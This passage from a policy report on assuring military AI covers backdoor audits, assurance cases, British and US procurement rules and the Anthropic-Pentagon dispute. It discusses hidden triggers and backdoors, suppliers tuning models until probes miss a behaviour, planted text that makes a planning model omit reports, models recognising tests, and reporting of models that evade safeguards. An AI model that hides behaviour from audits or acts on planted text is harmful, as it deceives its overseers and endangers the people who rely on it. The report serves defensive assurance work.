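In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge could distinguish passages that activate a given neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Anthropic published supporting evidence the same month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. One neuron, for instance, responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both.

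Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the critics, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Model size is another concern. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the Goodfire measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

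The optimists and critics disagree less than it seems, because a person can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how a million of them together produce a plan. An auditor also has to worry about the 2 to 4 per cent of poles that remain unexplained. In a model with a million neurons, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles, more than enough to hide a backdoor.

Two leading research teams have lowered their ambitions. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that can help with safety within months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Auditors of military AI should likewise be required to answer a specific question about a model instead of explaining all of it.

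### A pass-or-fail test or supporting evidence

People who think audits are too immature for a pass-or-fail requirement can point to the innocent models in the British game, and to the number of false alarms a scanner would raise if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one recogniser in 100 has a planted backdoor, and that a scanner correctly classifies 94 per cent of clean models and 94 per cent of backdoored ones, in line with ODSCAN's overall accuracy. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch about nine of the ten backdoors and also flag 59 clean models. If a ministry rejected every flagged model, 86 per cent of the models it rejected would have no backdoor. The real share of backdoored models may be lower than one in 100, since Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers have not yet appeared outside research.

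Goodhart's law applies to audits too. A supplier that has to satisfy a known probe may adjust the model until the probe stops detecting a behaviour that the model still has. The ministry would then approve a bad model and lose a useful probe.

Audits can still be worth requiring because they sometimes find things that no other method would, such as test awareness that does not appear in the model's output. They also cost little by the standards of defence procurement. The British auditors spent 240 person-hours on five models, and a scan of a small recogniser takes minutes. In the example above, a clean scan would reduce the chance of a backdoor from one in 100 to about one in 1,500, which is useful, though it does not prove there is none.

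It is better to require the audit but let the consequence depend on whether tests confirm its findings. Trigger inversion produces a pattern that might trigger the hidden behavior, and testers can paint it on a vehicle and see what the drone model reports. If the model misidentifies the vehicle, the ministry has a repeatable test failure and can reject the model without having to trust the scanner. An unconfirmed suspicion should lead to more testing, and a clean audit should count as weak evidence that the model has no hidden trigger. Auditors should also have to show their success rate on a set of models with and without planted triggers, because otherwise nobody can tell how reliable their stated confidence is.

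Confirmation will be easier for the drone model than for the planning model. A recogniser chooses from a fixed list of vehicles, so a scanner can search for patterns that make it mistake any one type for another. A buyer can also afford to train dozens of clean recognisers for comparison. Small vision models may also be easier to interpret. Cammarata could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model with modern design improvements. A ministry could already reasonably require a backdoor scan, with physical confirmation, before approving such systems.

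A frontier language model has no fixed list of wrong answers, and its trigger might be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion weights, reasoning models and agents among the areas that TrojAI did not cover. They also found that detectors designed for images often fail on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods. An audit of the planning model should therefore remain supporting evidence for now.

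According to Reese and colleagues, nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure it is gone. A ministry that confirms a backdoor in a model should discard the model, or at least the affected version, instead of paying the supplier to repair it.

### When the buyer has no weights

Many suppliers of frontier models will not hand over the weights. The buyer then cannot use probes, features or steering, and has to rely on behaviour. AuditBench is somewhat encouraging, since its three most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. However, they needed more control than a chat window gives, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's answer, and a supplier would have to allow this. Methods that relied on behaviour alone also did badly in the British game, whose organisers had prepared the models to withstand them.

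The supplier can instead run the audit itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, or let cleared outsiders run it on the supplier's machines. The supplier's staff know the model better than outsiders do, but they have an interest in finding nothing wrong. The ministry could reduce this problem by choosing the questions and by sending the supplier's auditors a few open models, some with planted behaviours and some without, to see how many they judge correctly. It would still need to check that the audited model is the one its officers use, because it cannot compare the files without the weights.

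## Assurance cases: joining the evidence into one argument

Suppose the ministry now has a red-team log for its planning model, a table of scores for each tested condition and an audit of the model's internals. An official still has to decide whether officers may use the model, and none of these records is enough to decide that alone. An assurance case combines them into an argument about a stated use. The best-known kind is the safety case. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* gives the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a given application in a given context".

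*Argument-based assurance cases*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "an insider cannot make this model name an informant". The evidence might be a record that six testers tried for 200 hours and failed. The argument is the reason that record supports the claim, namely that a real insider would have no more skill, time or access than the testers. A careful case also lists its assumptions, which it relies on without proof, and its known doubts, which are unresolved reasons the claim might be false.

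### A small case for the planning model

The main claim could be "Version 4 of the model is acceptably safe for comparing resupply plans on this network until 30 June, provided that an officer checks every plan and the model cannot issue orders." The case must define "acceptably", so suppose the staff officers who do this work now make a serious error in one plan in 50, and the ministry will accept no higher rate from the model. Four supporting claims, with invented results, might then read as follows.

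| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders cannot extract an informant's name | Six red-teamers failed in 200 hours | Real insiders have no better tools | New attacks will appear |
| Planted text rarely hides a report from the officer | 4 of 400 planted texts worked on the model; officers noticed 18 of 20 omissions | Officers check as carefully in a crisis | Only 20 omissions tried |
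| Serious errors occur in fewer than one plan in 100 | None in 299 scenarios from the operating envelope | The scenarios resemble real operations | The model may have recognised the tests |
| No hidden objective distorts the ranking of plans | An interpretability audit found none | The auditors looked for the right thing | Audits miss many hidden objectives |

The second claim began as "the model ignores planted text", which the red team disproved. The writers therefore added a safeguard in which ordinary software lists every document the model received and the officer compares the list with the summary. If 1 per cent of planted texts work on the model and officers miss 10 per cent of the omissions, about one planted text in 1,000 succeeds. If the attempts are independent, an enemy who plants 1,000 texts still has a 63 per cent chance of hiding at least one report. The official might respond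 by keeping intercepted email away from the model.

An assurance case can be weak as a whole even if each of its claims is fairly well supported. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the first three claims and 70 per cent sure of the fourth. In the worst case, the doubts add up to 5 + 5 + 5 + 30 = 45 per cent, so the assessor can be only 55 per cent sure that all four hold. If officers also draft one plan without the model, and the assessor is 80 per cent sure that this would expose a distorted ranking, the doubt about the fourth claim falls from 30 per cent to 6, and the total to 21. However, the second and fourth claims would then both depend on attentive officers, so both safeguards could fail in the same exhausting week.

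It is still uncertain whether the model behaves in use as it did in the tests, and the first three claims all assume that it does. The audit is the only direct evidence on this, and current audits are too unreliable to settle it. The writers should record it as an open doubt, which is a good reason for the narrow role and the expiry date.

### What British policy requires

British defence projects wrote safety cases long before they used machine learning. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for whole systems, and 00-055 covers their software. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* gives projects guidance on approving and periodically reviewing a case. In November 2024 the ministry added a directive on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936.

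Under JSP 936, project teams must include AI-specific safety risks in the system's wider safety case. They must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs outside the intended conditions, and test both old and new behaviour after an update. The directive recommends ("should") but does not require ("must") that teams provide evidence that their testing was sufficient, although that is the step that turns test results into an argument.

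Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. The organisation's board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants. The risk that remains after safeguards determines who approves a project. The organisation itself approves projects with minor or moderate risk, a defence-wide committee approves those with major risk, and the same civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers approve those with severe or critical risk. If a system is so difficult to assure that too much risk remains, officials must not adopt AI for the task.

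Officials must require suppliers to prove their competence and to explain why any third-party software has not undermined confidence in the product. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented. A supplier that builds a planning model on another company's language model may be unable to document this, because it may not know what data the other company used. Teams that cannot comply may "tailor" the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. The directive's cover note calls the directive in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state".

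Its scope leaves another gap. It covers tools that help to develop courses of action, but exempts common office tools where the risk from their output is low. The same language model could need full assurance for comparing plans and none for summarising documents, even though text planted in a document can also cause harm through a summary.

### How far practice has got

A year later the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the senior officers' first statements. Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer. The report describes responsible AI in the ministry as at a "formative stage" and identifies the shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge across the statements. Organisations also complained of uneven suppliers and inconsistent contract terms. The officers do not test or certify systems themselves. The report concludes that governance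 matches the level of AI activity, but it relies on the organisations' own accounts. Without a count of the systems that reviewers restricted or refused, outsiders cannot tell whether the process has caught anything dangerous.

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined JSP 936 in a June 2026 paper, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*). In a structured interpretive review, they worked through the directive's requirements and asked what would make each one hard to carry out. They grouped the difficulties into eight areas, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. The review identifies gaps in the directive, but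 a trial on a live project would be needed to show which of the eight areas causes the most trouble.

Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook (2026) that indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence. The Pentagon has a comparable proposal in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which organises evidence around explicit "assurance claims" and provides for collecting more after a system enters service.

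### Writing the case with the supplier

The supplier knows how it built the model, while the ministry knows how officers will use it, so neither can write a good assurance case alone. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) proposes that they write it together. The study, for the Alan Turing Institute, drew on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

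The shared document is a "system card" with six parts: a summary, the mission and its legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for monitoring and review. Suppliers would help with three of them. Powell and Oswald found that existing model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models, often mix claims with evidence. One official told them that people could simply write down an opinion. Their template therefore puts a space for evidence beside each instruction. Guidance on acceptable evidence would accompany the template, and contract terms would oblige suppliers to share information. People who did not fill in the card would assess it.

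Powell and Oswald also considered full argument diagrams, in which each claim branches into smaller claims and then into evidence. These put more pressure on suppliers to justify their claims, but they are laborious to write and hard to compare. The card is a sensible compromise for a busy agency, but a supplier can put something in every box without explaining why it is enough. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can become a "rubber-stamping exercise", and they recommend trying the card on real systems first.

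Trade secrets make it harder to write a case jointly. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests dividing a case into modules so that a supplier can hide the contents of its own. The ministry would then see the claim that the supplier's module supports but not the reasoning behind it. For the planning model, the hidden module would probably contain the training data and the safeguards, which the ministry has most reason to ask about.

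### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, shows what strict rules of evidence can achieve. USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, reports that the submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, provided this did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints on the whole submarine. The Navy had these results before Thresher sailed. It does not know the exact cause of the loss but believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

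SUBSAFE, which the Navy created that June, certifies a submarine only on objective quality evidence, meaning recorded facts based on measurements or tests that others can verify, such as weld records and pressure-test forms signed by the worker responsible. Sullivan explained that the Navy cannot certify a submarine without such evidence, however skilled the workers or good their work. Separate reviewers check the records, and auditors inspect a sample of the work. The certifying official must hear and resolve dissenting opinions before approving sea trials, and a second review follows the trials. Any later work on a certified part requires new signed records. The programme covers only watertightness and the ability to recover from flooding, and leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to others.

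From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. From then until 2023 it lost only one, according to NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023). That submarine, USS Scorpion, was lost in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification.

The comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because 13 of the 16 earlier losses came before 1945. From 1945 to 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every six years. Even at that rate, it would have lost nine or ten in the next 60 years. Better designs and training must also have helped, but such a large fall is hard to explain without SUBSAFE.

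The programme's success still put it at risk of complacency. In the mid-1980s, after audits had found discrepancies and several components had failed, a senior review group found that complacency had set in and that staff were starting to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. By then, the Navy had set up an independent safety office to strengthen the checks.

### The Nimrod safety case

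On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

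That inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. But the aircraft had built that record partly under easier conditions. In a speech reproduced in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave described heavier use from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and growing maintenance problems as the fleet aged.

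People draw opposite lessons from this. Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes his judgment as evidence that safety cases are crucial when people use them properly. Critics, the best known being the engineer Nancy Leveson, doubt the approach itself. Sujan and colleagues (2016) report that safety cases are accepted practice in several British industries, but that some studies found little evidence that they work as a regulatory tool. The critics have a point, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

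### When a case reveals danger

The Nimrod team assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, whereas SUBSAFE treats a submarine as uncertified until the evidence supports certification. A case is more likely to reveal danger if its writers begin with the ways the system could cause harm and treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse approval. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave favours the name "Risk Cases", which at least draws attention first to what could go wrong. For the planning model, a year without a known incident should count as only weak evidence of safety if officers used the model only in peacetime.

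SUBSAFE's rules transfer only partly to AI. The ministry can insist on a signed record of every trial, with the model version, exact input, output and scorer's name, which would expose tests that nobody ran. But engineers understand why a sound weld holds at depth, and no comparable theory explains why a model that resisted six testers would resist a seventh. The strict standard better fits the ordinary software around the model: the access rule, the list of documents and the block on issuing orders. The ministry could certify those parts as the Navy certifies a hull, and leave the doubts about the model itself unresolved in the assurance case.

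A case also needs reviewers who can find its faults. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* identifies the lack of objective criteria as an obstacle. The ministry could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a case with a deliberate flaw, such as red-team results from an earlier version of the model. If most reviewers approve it, their approval of real cases is weak evidence that those cases are sound.

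## What contracts can make suppliers disclose

The supplier initially holds much of the evidence for an assurance case, including the training data and the tests that its model failed. It has little reason to share this evidence once it has won the contract, so a ministry has to make disclosure a term of the contract while other firms are still competing for it.

### From a property to a deliverable

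A deliverable is something a supplier must hand over before the buyer pays. For a hidden property, it is usually a record. Pentagon contracts list such records as data items, each with its own content, format and due date. One item for the drone model might be a file that gives the weather, terrain and sensor for every training image. The format matters because testers have to use the data. Courtney (2026), a US Navy lieutenant, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, that the American armed services label data differently. When one service takes over another's model, its testers may therefore have to reformat their own test data before checking the model.

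The contract also needs an acceptance test that the delivered version must pass before the buyer accepts it. Inspection rights let the buyer check the supplier's claims. Auditors can use the weights to search for backdoors, and testers can use the training data to choose images unlike any the model was trained on. Complete test logs would reveal if a supplier had tried 27 variants and reported only the best. A duty to report changes and incidents after delivery keeps the evidence current. The contract must also provide a remedy for failure, such as withheld payment, rework at the supplier's expense or termination.

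The wording of a clause decides how much of this the buyer gets. A weak clause on the drone model's performance in snow might read:

> The supplier shall use reasonable efforts to ensure that the model performs robustly in all expected weather, and shall make test results available on request.

A strong clause for the same property, with invented numbers, might read:

> With each version of the model, the supplier shall deliver the model's files, a list of its training images by weather and terrain, and the logs of every test the supplier ran. The buyer's testers shall run that version on images the supplier has not seen, showing 200 armoured and 200 civilian vehicles in snow. The buyer shall accept the version only if it finds at least 170 of the armoured vehicles and labels no more than four of the civilian vehicles as armoured. The supplier shall report any change to the model before installing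 it, and any failure in use within seven days of learning of it. A changed model must pass the test again, on new images. The buyer shall withhold 20 per cent of the price until a version passes, and the supplier shall correct failures at its own cost. After two failed retests, the buyer may end the contract.

Under the weak clause, a supplier that tried and failed has still kept its promise, because "reasonable efforts" refers to the firm's conduct, not the model's performance. The buyer can ask for test results, but the supplier chooses which tests to run and may run them on an earlier version of the model. The strong clause requires recorded facts that others can verify, similar to the objective quality evidence used in the US Navy's submarine programme.

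The pass mark of 170 is deliberately higher than 80 per cent of 200. A model that finds exactly 80 per cent of vehicles in snow would pass just over half the time if the mark were 160, but has about a 4 per cent chance at 170. The clause limits retests because three attempts would raise that chance to about 12 per cent, even if the supplier improved nothing.

The remedy has to cost the supplier more than fixing the fault. Suppose the contract is worth $10 million and retraining the model for snow would cost $1.5 million. If the buyer withholds 5 per cent until the fault is fixed, the supplier saves $1 million by leaving it. If the buyer withholds 20 per cent, the supplier saves $500,000 by fixing it. Penalties for unreported changes must also account for the chance of being caught. If reporting a change costs the supplier $200,000 in retesting and delay, and surprise inspections catch one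 unreported change in four, the penalty must exceed $800,000 to make reporting cheaper on average.

### Commercial licences and prototype agreements

A ministry can bargain for broad rights over a system it pays a firm to develop, but it has a weaker position when it buys something the firm already sells. Courtney explains that many military AI contracts fall under the federal rules for commercial products, where officials often accept the seller's ordinary licence instead of negotiating for the right to use the product for any government purpose. Such a licence may restrict use to one programme, one group of users or one environment. A firm with millions of customers also has little reason to give one of them access to its weights and training records.

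The Pentagon buys many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. They attract firms that would not accept a standard defence contract. But the standard clauses on data rights do not apply automatically, so the buyer gets only the rights it negotiates. An office that wants a prototype in three months may not think to ask for training logs. If the prototype succeeds, it can often go into production without a new competition, so the supplier has no rivals at that stage.

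Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, observe that the Pentagon increasingly obtains generative AI through licences and commercial platforms. AI that runs on equipment in the field fits traditional acquisition better, with a programme office responsible for integration and upgrades. The ministry will therefore probably license the planning model and negotiate a contract for the drone model. If so, it will have fewer rights over the planning model, which is also harder to test.

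### The missing acceptance criteria

Even a programme office with plenty of bargaining power has to know what to ask for. Lugo and Davis examined whether the Pentagon's main route for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, gives enough guidance. They invented two acquisitions, an AI system that recommends targets and conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights, and followed both through the pathway's planning phase. At each step they judged whether official policy gave explicit, partial or no support on matters such as data rights, testing and human oversight. The comparison helped them distinguish problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the policy.

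The pathway handled modular development and general cybersecurity well. It gave weak or no direction on training data, on tracing a model's origins, and on when to retrain a model whose performance has drifted. The policies directed the targeting programme to protect its data and plan for data ownership, but they did not specify how to document the data's origin, how good the labels must be, or what data the supplier must deliver for later retraining. An office that receives badly labelled images therefore has no official threshold for rejecting them and has to write its own acceptance criteria.

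Lugo and Davis found that some of the missing guidance exists in supplementary documents, but that offices are left to interpret these inconsistently. They recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the planning documents that every programme must already write. Under the rules they reviewed, an inexperienced office could comply fully and still sign the weak clause. Their judgements rest on written policy and invented programmes, so a capable office may do better in practice than the rules require.

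### What Congress and the White House have ordered

Congress dealt with part of this in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the security of its AI. The policy must cover tampering with models, planted instructions, jailbreaks, theft of models and attacks through the supply chain. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress asked for a report on the Pentagon's existing practices, including gaps in its defences, by 31 August 2026.

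Section 1513 affects contractors more directly. According to Courtney, it requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, which the Pentagon must build onto existing schemes such as its cybersecurity certification for suppliers. Courtney expects the new standards to reach suppliers the same way the old ones did. Together, the two sections address attackers and insiders, so they cover misuse and tampering but hardly address failures involving snow or flattery. Courtney also warns that the security rules and the Pentagon's test manual operate separately. A system could pass its operational tests and still be easy to attack.

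NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum, addresses a different risk, that a company could interfere with an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade such a system or prevent its use. Companies also may not materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. This last rule helps testers, because an unreported update invalidates their results. However, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to repair it.

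The memorandum also directs agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. The rule extends to subcontractors. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, including for test arrangements, and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Since the policies include reliability and robustness, an agency could in principle use the rule against a firm that keeps delivering unreliable models. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) instead describes the rule's targets as companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

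### Certification tiers and an AI bill of materials

Courtney's proposal, which is more detailed than any of these rules, would match the scrutiny to the risk. Defense Secretary Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release, but approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months.

| Tier | Typical uses | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, administration | Automated checks within 72 hours |
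| 2 | Intelligence analysis, logistics, maintenance forecasts | 15-day review of a model that another service has certified |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | Full assurance case under a joint authority |

The drone model would go into tier 3. The planning model is harder to place, because it summarises documents as well as analysing intelligence. If officials put it in tier 1, nobody would have time to attack it by hand. The British directive's exemption for office tools has much the same weakness. A buyer could avoid this by choosing the tier according to the harm a wrong output could cause, whatever the supplier calls the product.

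Every model would travel with an AI bill of materials, a standard package of seven records:

- a model card with the model's design, performance and known biases
- a data card on the training and test data
- a history of how the supplier trained the model
- a list of components that others had already trained, with their origins and licences
- a list of the software on which the model depends
- the results of red-teaming
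- the government's rights over each component

Courtney wants the Pentagon to make the first two mandatory contract deliverables, and would make red-teaming a compulsory stage of model testing.

The list of pre-trained components may prove the most useful item. If auditors found a backdoor in an open vision model, the Pentagon could use these lists to identify within hours every drone that uses the model, whereas today it might have to ask each supplier. But the list would not reveal the backdoor itself, and the supplier writes most of the package, so a bill of materials works best alongside an acceptance test and a right to inspect. Courtney does not estimate the scheme's cost and acknowledges this as a limitation.

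### Reporting after the sale

The Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, focuses on what suppliers learn later. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations. As Vincent reports, these companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their weights, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviour by their models. At least once every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days.

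The duty to report a model's own conduct matters most for hidden properties, because a developer may see signs of an unintended objective long before any customer does. But the bill has weak points. The seven days begin when somebody discovers that an issue is material, so a company that is slow to reach that conclusion has longer to report. A model that changes monthly could go through three versions between certifications. The supplier of a cheap drone model would probably fall below the threshold, even though the model's mistakes can kill people. PolicyRisk describes an earlier bill by Gillibrand, S. 4656, which had no cosponsors and set similar deadlines for both new and existing contracts.

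Information that suppliers disclose to the Pentagon does not necessarily reach anyone else. An executive order of 20 November 2026, summarised by Crowell & Moring, requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A committee that wanted a supplier's incident reports might therefore have to overcome official resistance to get them.

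### Access when the supplier fails or refuses

Unlike most of the American proposals, CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a set of recommendations for Britain's Ministry of Defence, does not assume that the supplier will still be there and willing to cooperate. Britain's standard contract terms were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or model weights. CSIS recommends new clauses that give the ministry specified rights over each kind of material, including evaluation data.

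Contracts above a set threshold would require a neutral third party to hold copies of the weights, training data and configuration files in escrow, so that the ministry could recover them if the supplier went bankrupt or refused access. These contracts would also name a successor in advance, set a minimum notice period before the supplier could withdraw or materially change the service, and give the ministry step-in rights, which let a customer take over the work. Suppliers would have to disclose the models and components in their product and the countries where the computing takes place. Escrow could also help with assurance of the planning model if the contract allowed auditors to examine the deposited weights and testers to check that the fielded version matched them.

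CSIS also wants evidence at every stage of a contract, in proportion to the risk. Under its proposal, contracts would specify what triggers a decision on retraining, such as declining performance or incident reports from operators, and who makes that decision. They would also fund monitoring, because suppliers tend to neglect unpaid work.

The strong clause above requires a full retest after every change, which may be too slow for a model that needs frequent updates. CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same setting, while keeping the full process for a new design or a new use. This is sensible if the faster route still includes rerunning the automated tests in every condition.

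### The Anthropic dispute

Contracts can also remove a supplier's safeguards. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he formally determined that Claude presented a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

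The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with military operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, cited Anthropic's power to alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

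Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" and suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. It argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for refusing to remove safety limits. It also said the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while treating Claude as dangerous for other contractors to use.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a federal judge in California set aside one designation on 27 August as "unlawful retaliation". The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the broader law behind it requires no bad motive. On the kill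 switch, it noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge read the law as covering deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of contract terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

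In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other firms: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent reports that they agreed to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Under that wording, the law and the officials who interpret it set the limits. The wording does not settle whether a model may still refuse a lawful request, which depends on training as well as on contract terms. The Pentagon has not given up Claude entirely. Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency uses Claude Mythos, for which NSPM-11 allows a waiver.

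Part of this dispute concerned a hidden property: whether a future version of Claude would refuse orders that the current one obeys. A contract could have made this observable by letting the Pentagon keep the approved version until it had tested the next one on a list of requests that the model must fulfil. The court accepted that Hegseth preferred to end the relationship entirely rather than take the time to examine every use. The rest of the dispute was about who decides whether a lawful use is acceptable, which no test could have settled.

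The episode may also make suppliers less candid. Questioning how a customer uses a model is different from reporting a fault in it, but a supplier's lawyers may now advise against both. Reporting rules would work better if they protected firms that disclose problems in good faith.

### The risk of driving suppliers away

Critics fear that evidence duties will also keep out new suppliers. Compliance costs about the same for large and small contracts. If preparing the evidence costs $300,000, that is 0.3 per cent of a $100 million contract but 15 per cent of a $2 million one. CSIS reports that ten suppliers already receive 39 per cent of the British ministry's procurement budget, while much of the country's AI talent works in smaller firms. Some of these firms have little to sell except their intellectual property, so requiring them to hand over their model weights threatens the whole business.

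Courtney accepts that broad rights for the government will reduce the number of suppliers, but argues that those who remain will be willing to support a system throughout its life. That argument is weak if the firm with the best model leaves. CSIS's more practical proposals are standard clauses, so that each firm need not negotiate its own, and a review of the rules on firms' existing intellectual property, which could remove terms that hurt small companies. It also suggests that the ministry expand its AI Model Arena, where it tests models under realistic conditions, so that a start-up would not need its own test range.

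Independent test results can also help newcomers, by giving a small firm with a robust model the proof of quality that honest sellers lack in Akerlof's used-car market. The ministry could make this evidence affordable by paying for it as a separate item in the contract, so that no bidder gains by leaving it out. Exemptions should depend on the harm a failure could do, not on the contract's value. A start-up selling software that forecasts demand for spare parts could reasonably skip most of the paperwork, but one selling a target recogniser for $2 million should still have to show that it works in snow.

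## Independent assurance bodies

Contracts can require suppliers to hand over test logs and training records, but someone still has to check that these are true and complete. The supplier wants to be paid, and the programme office that chose the supplier wants the system in service. An independent assurance body judges safety evidence and does not answer to the programme or supplier that produced it.

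### What makes a body independent

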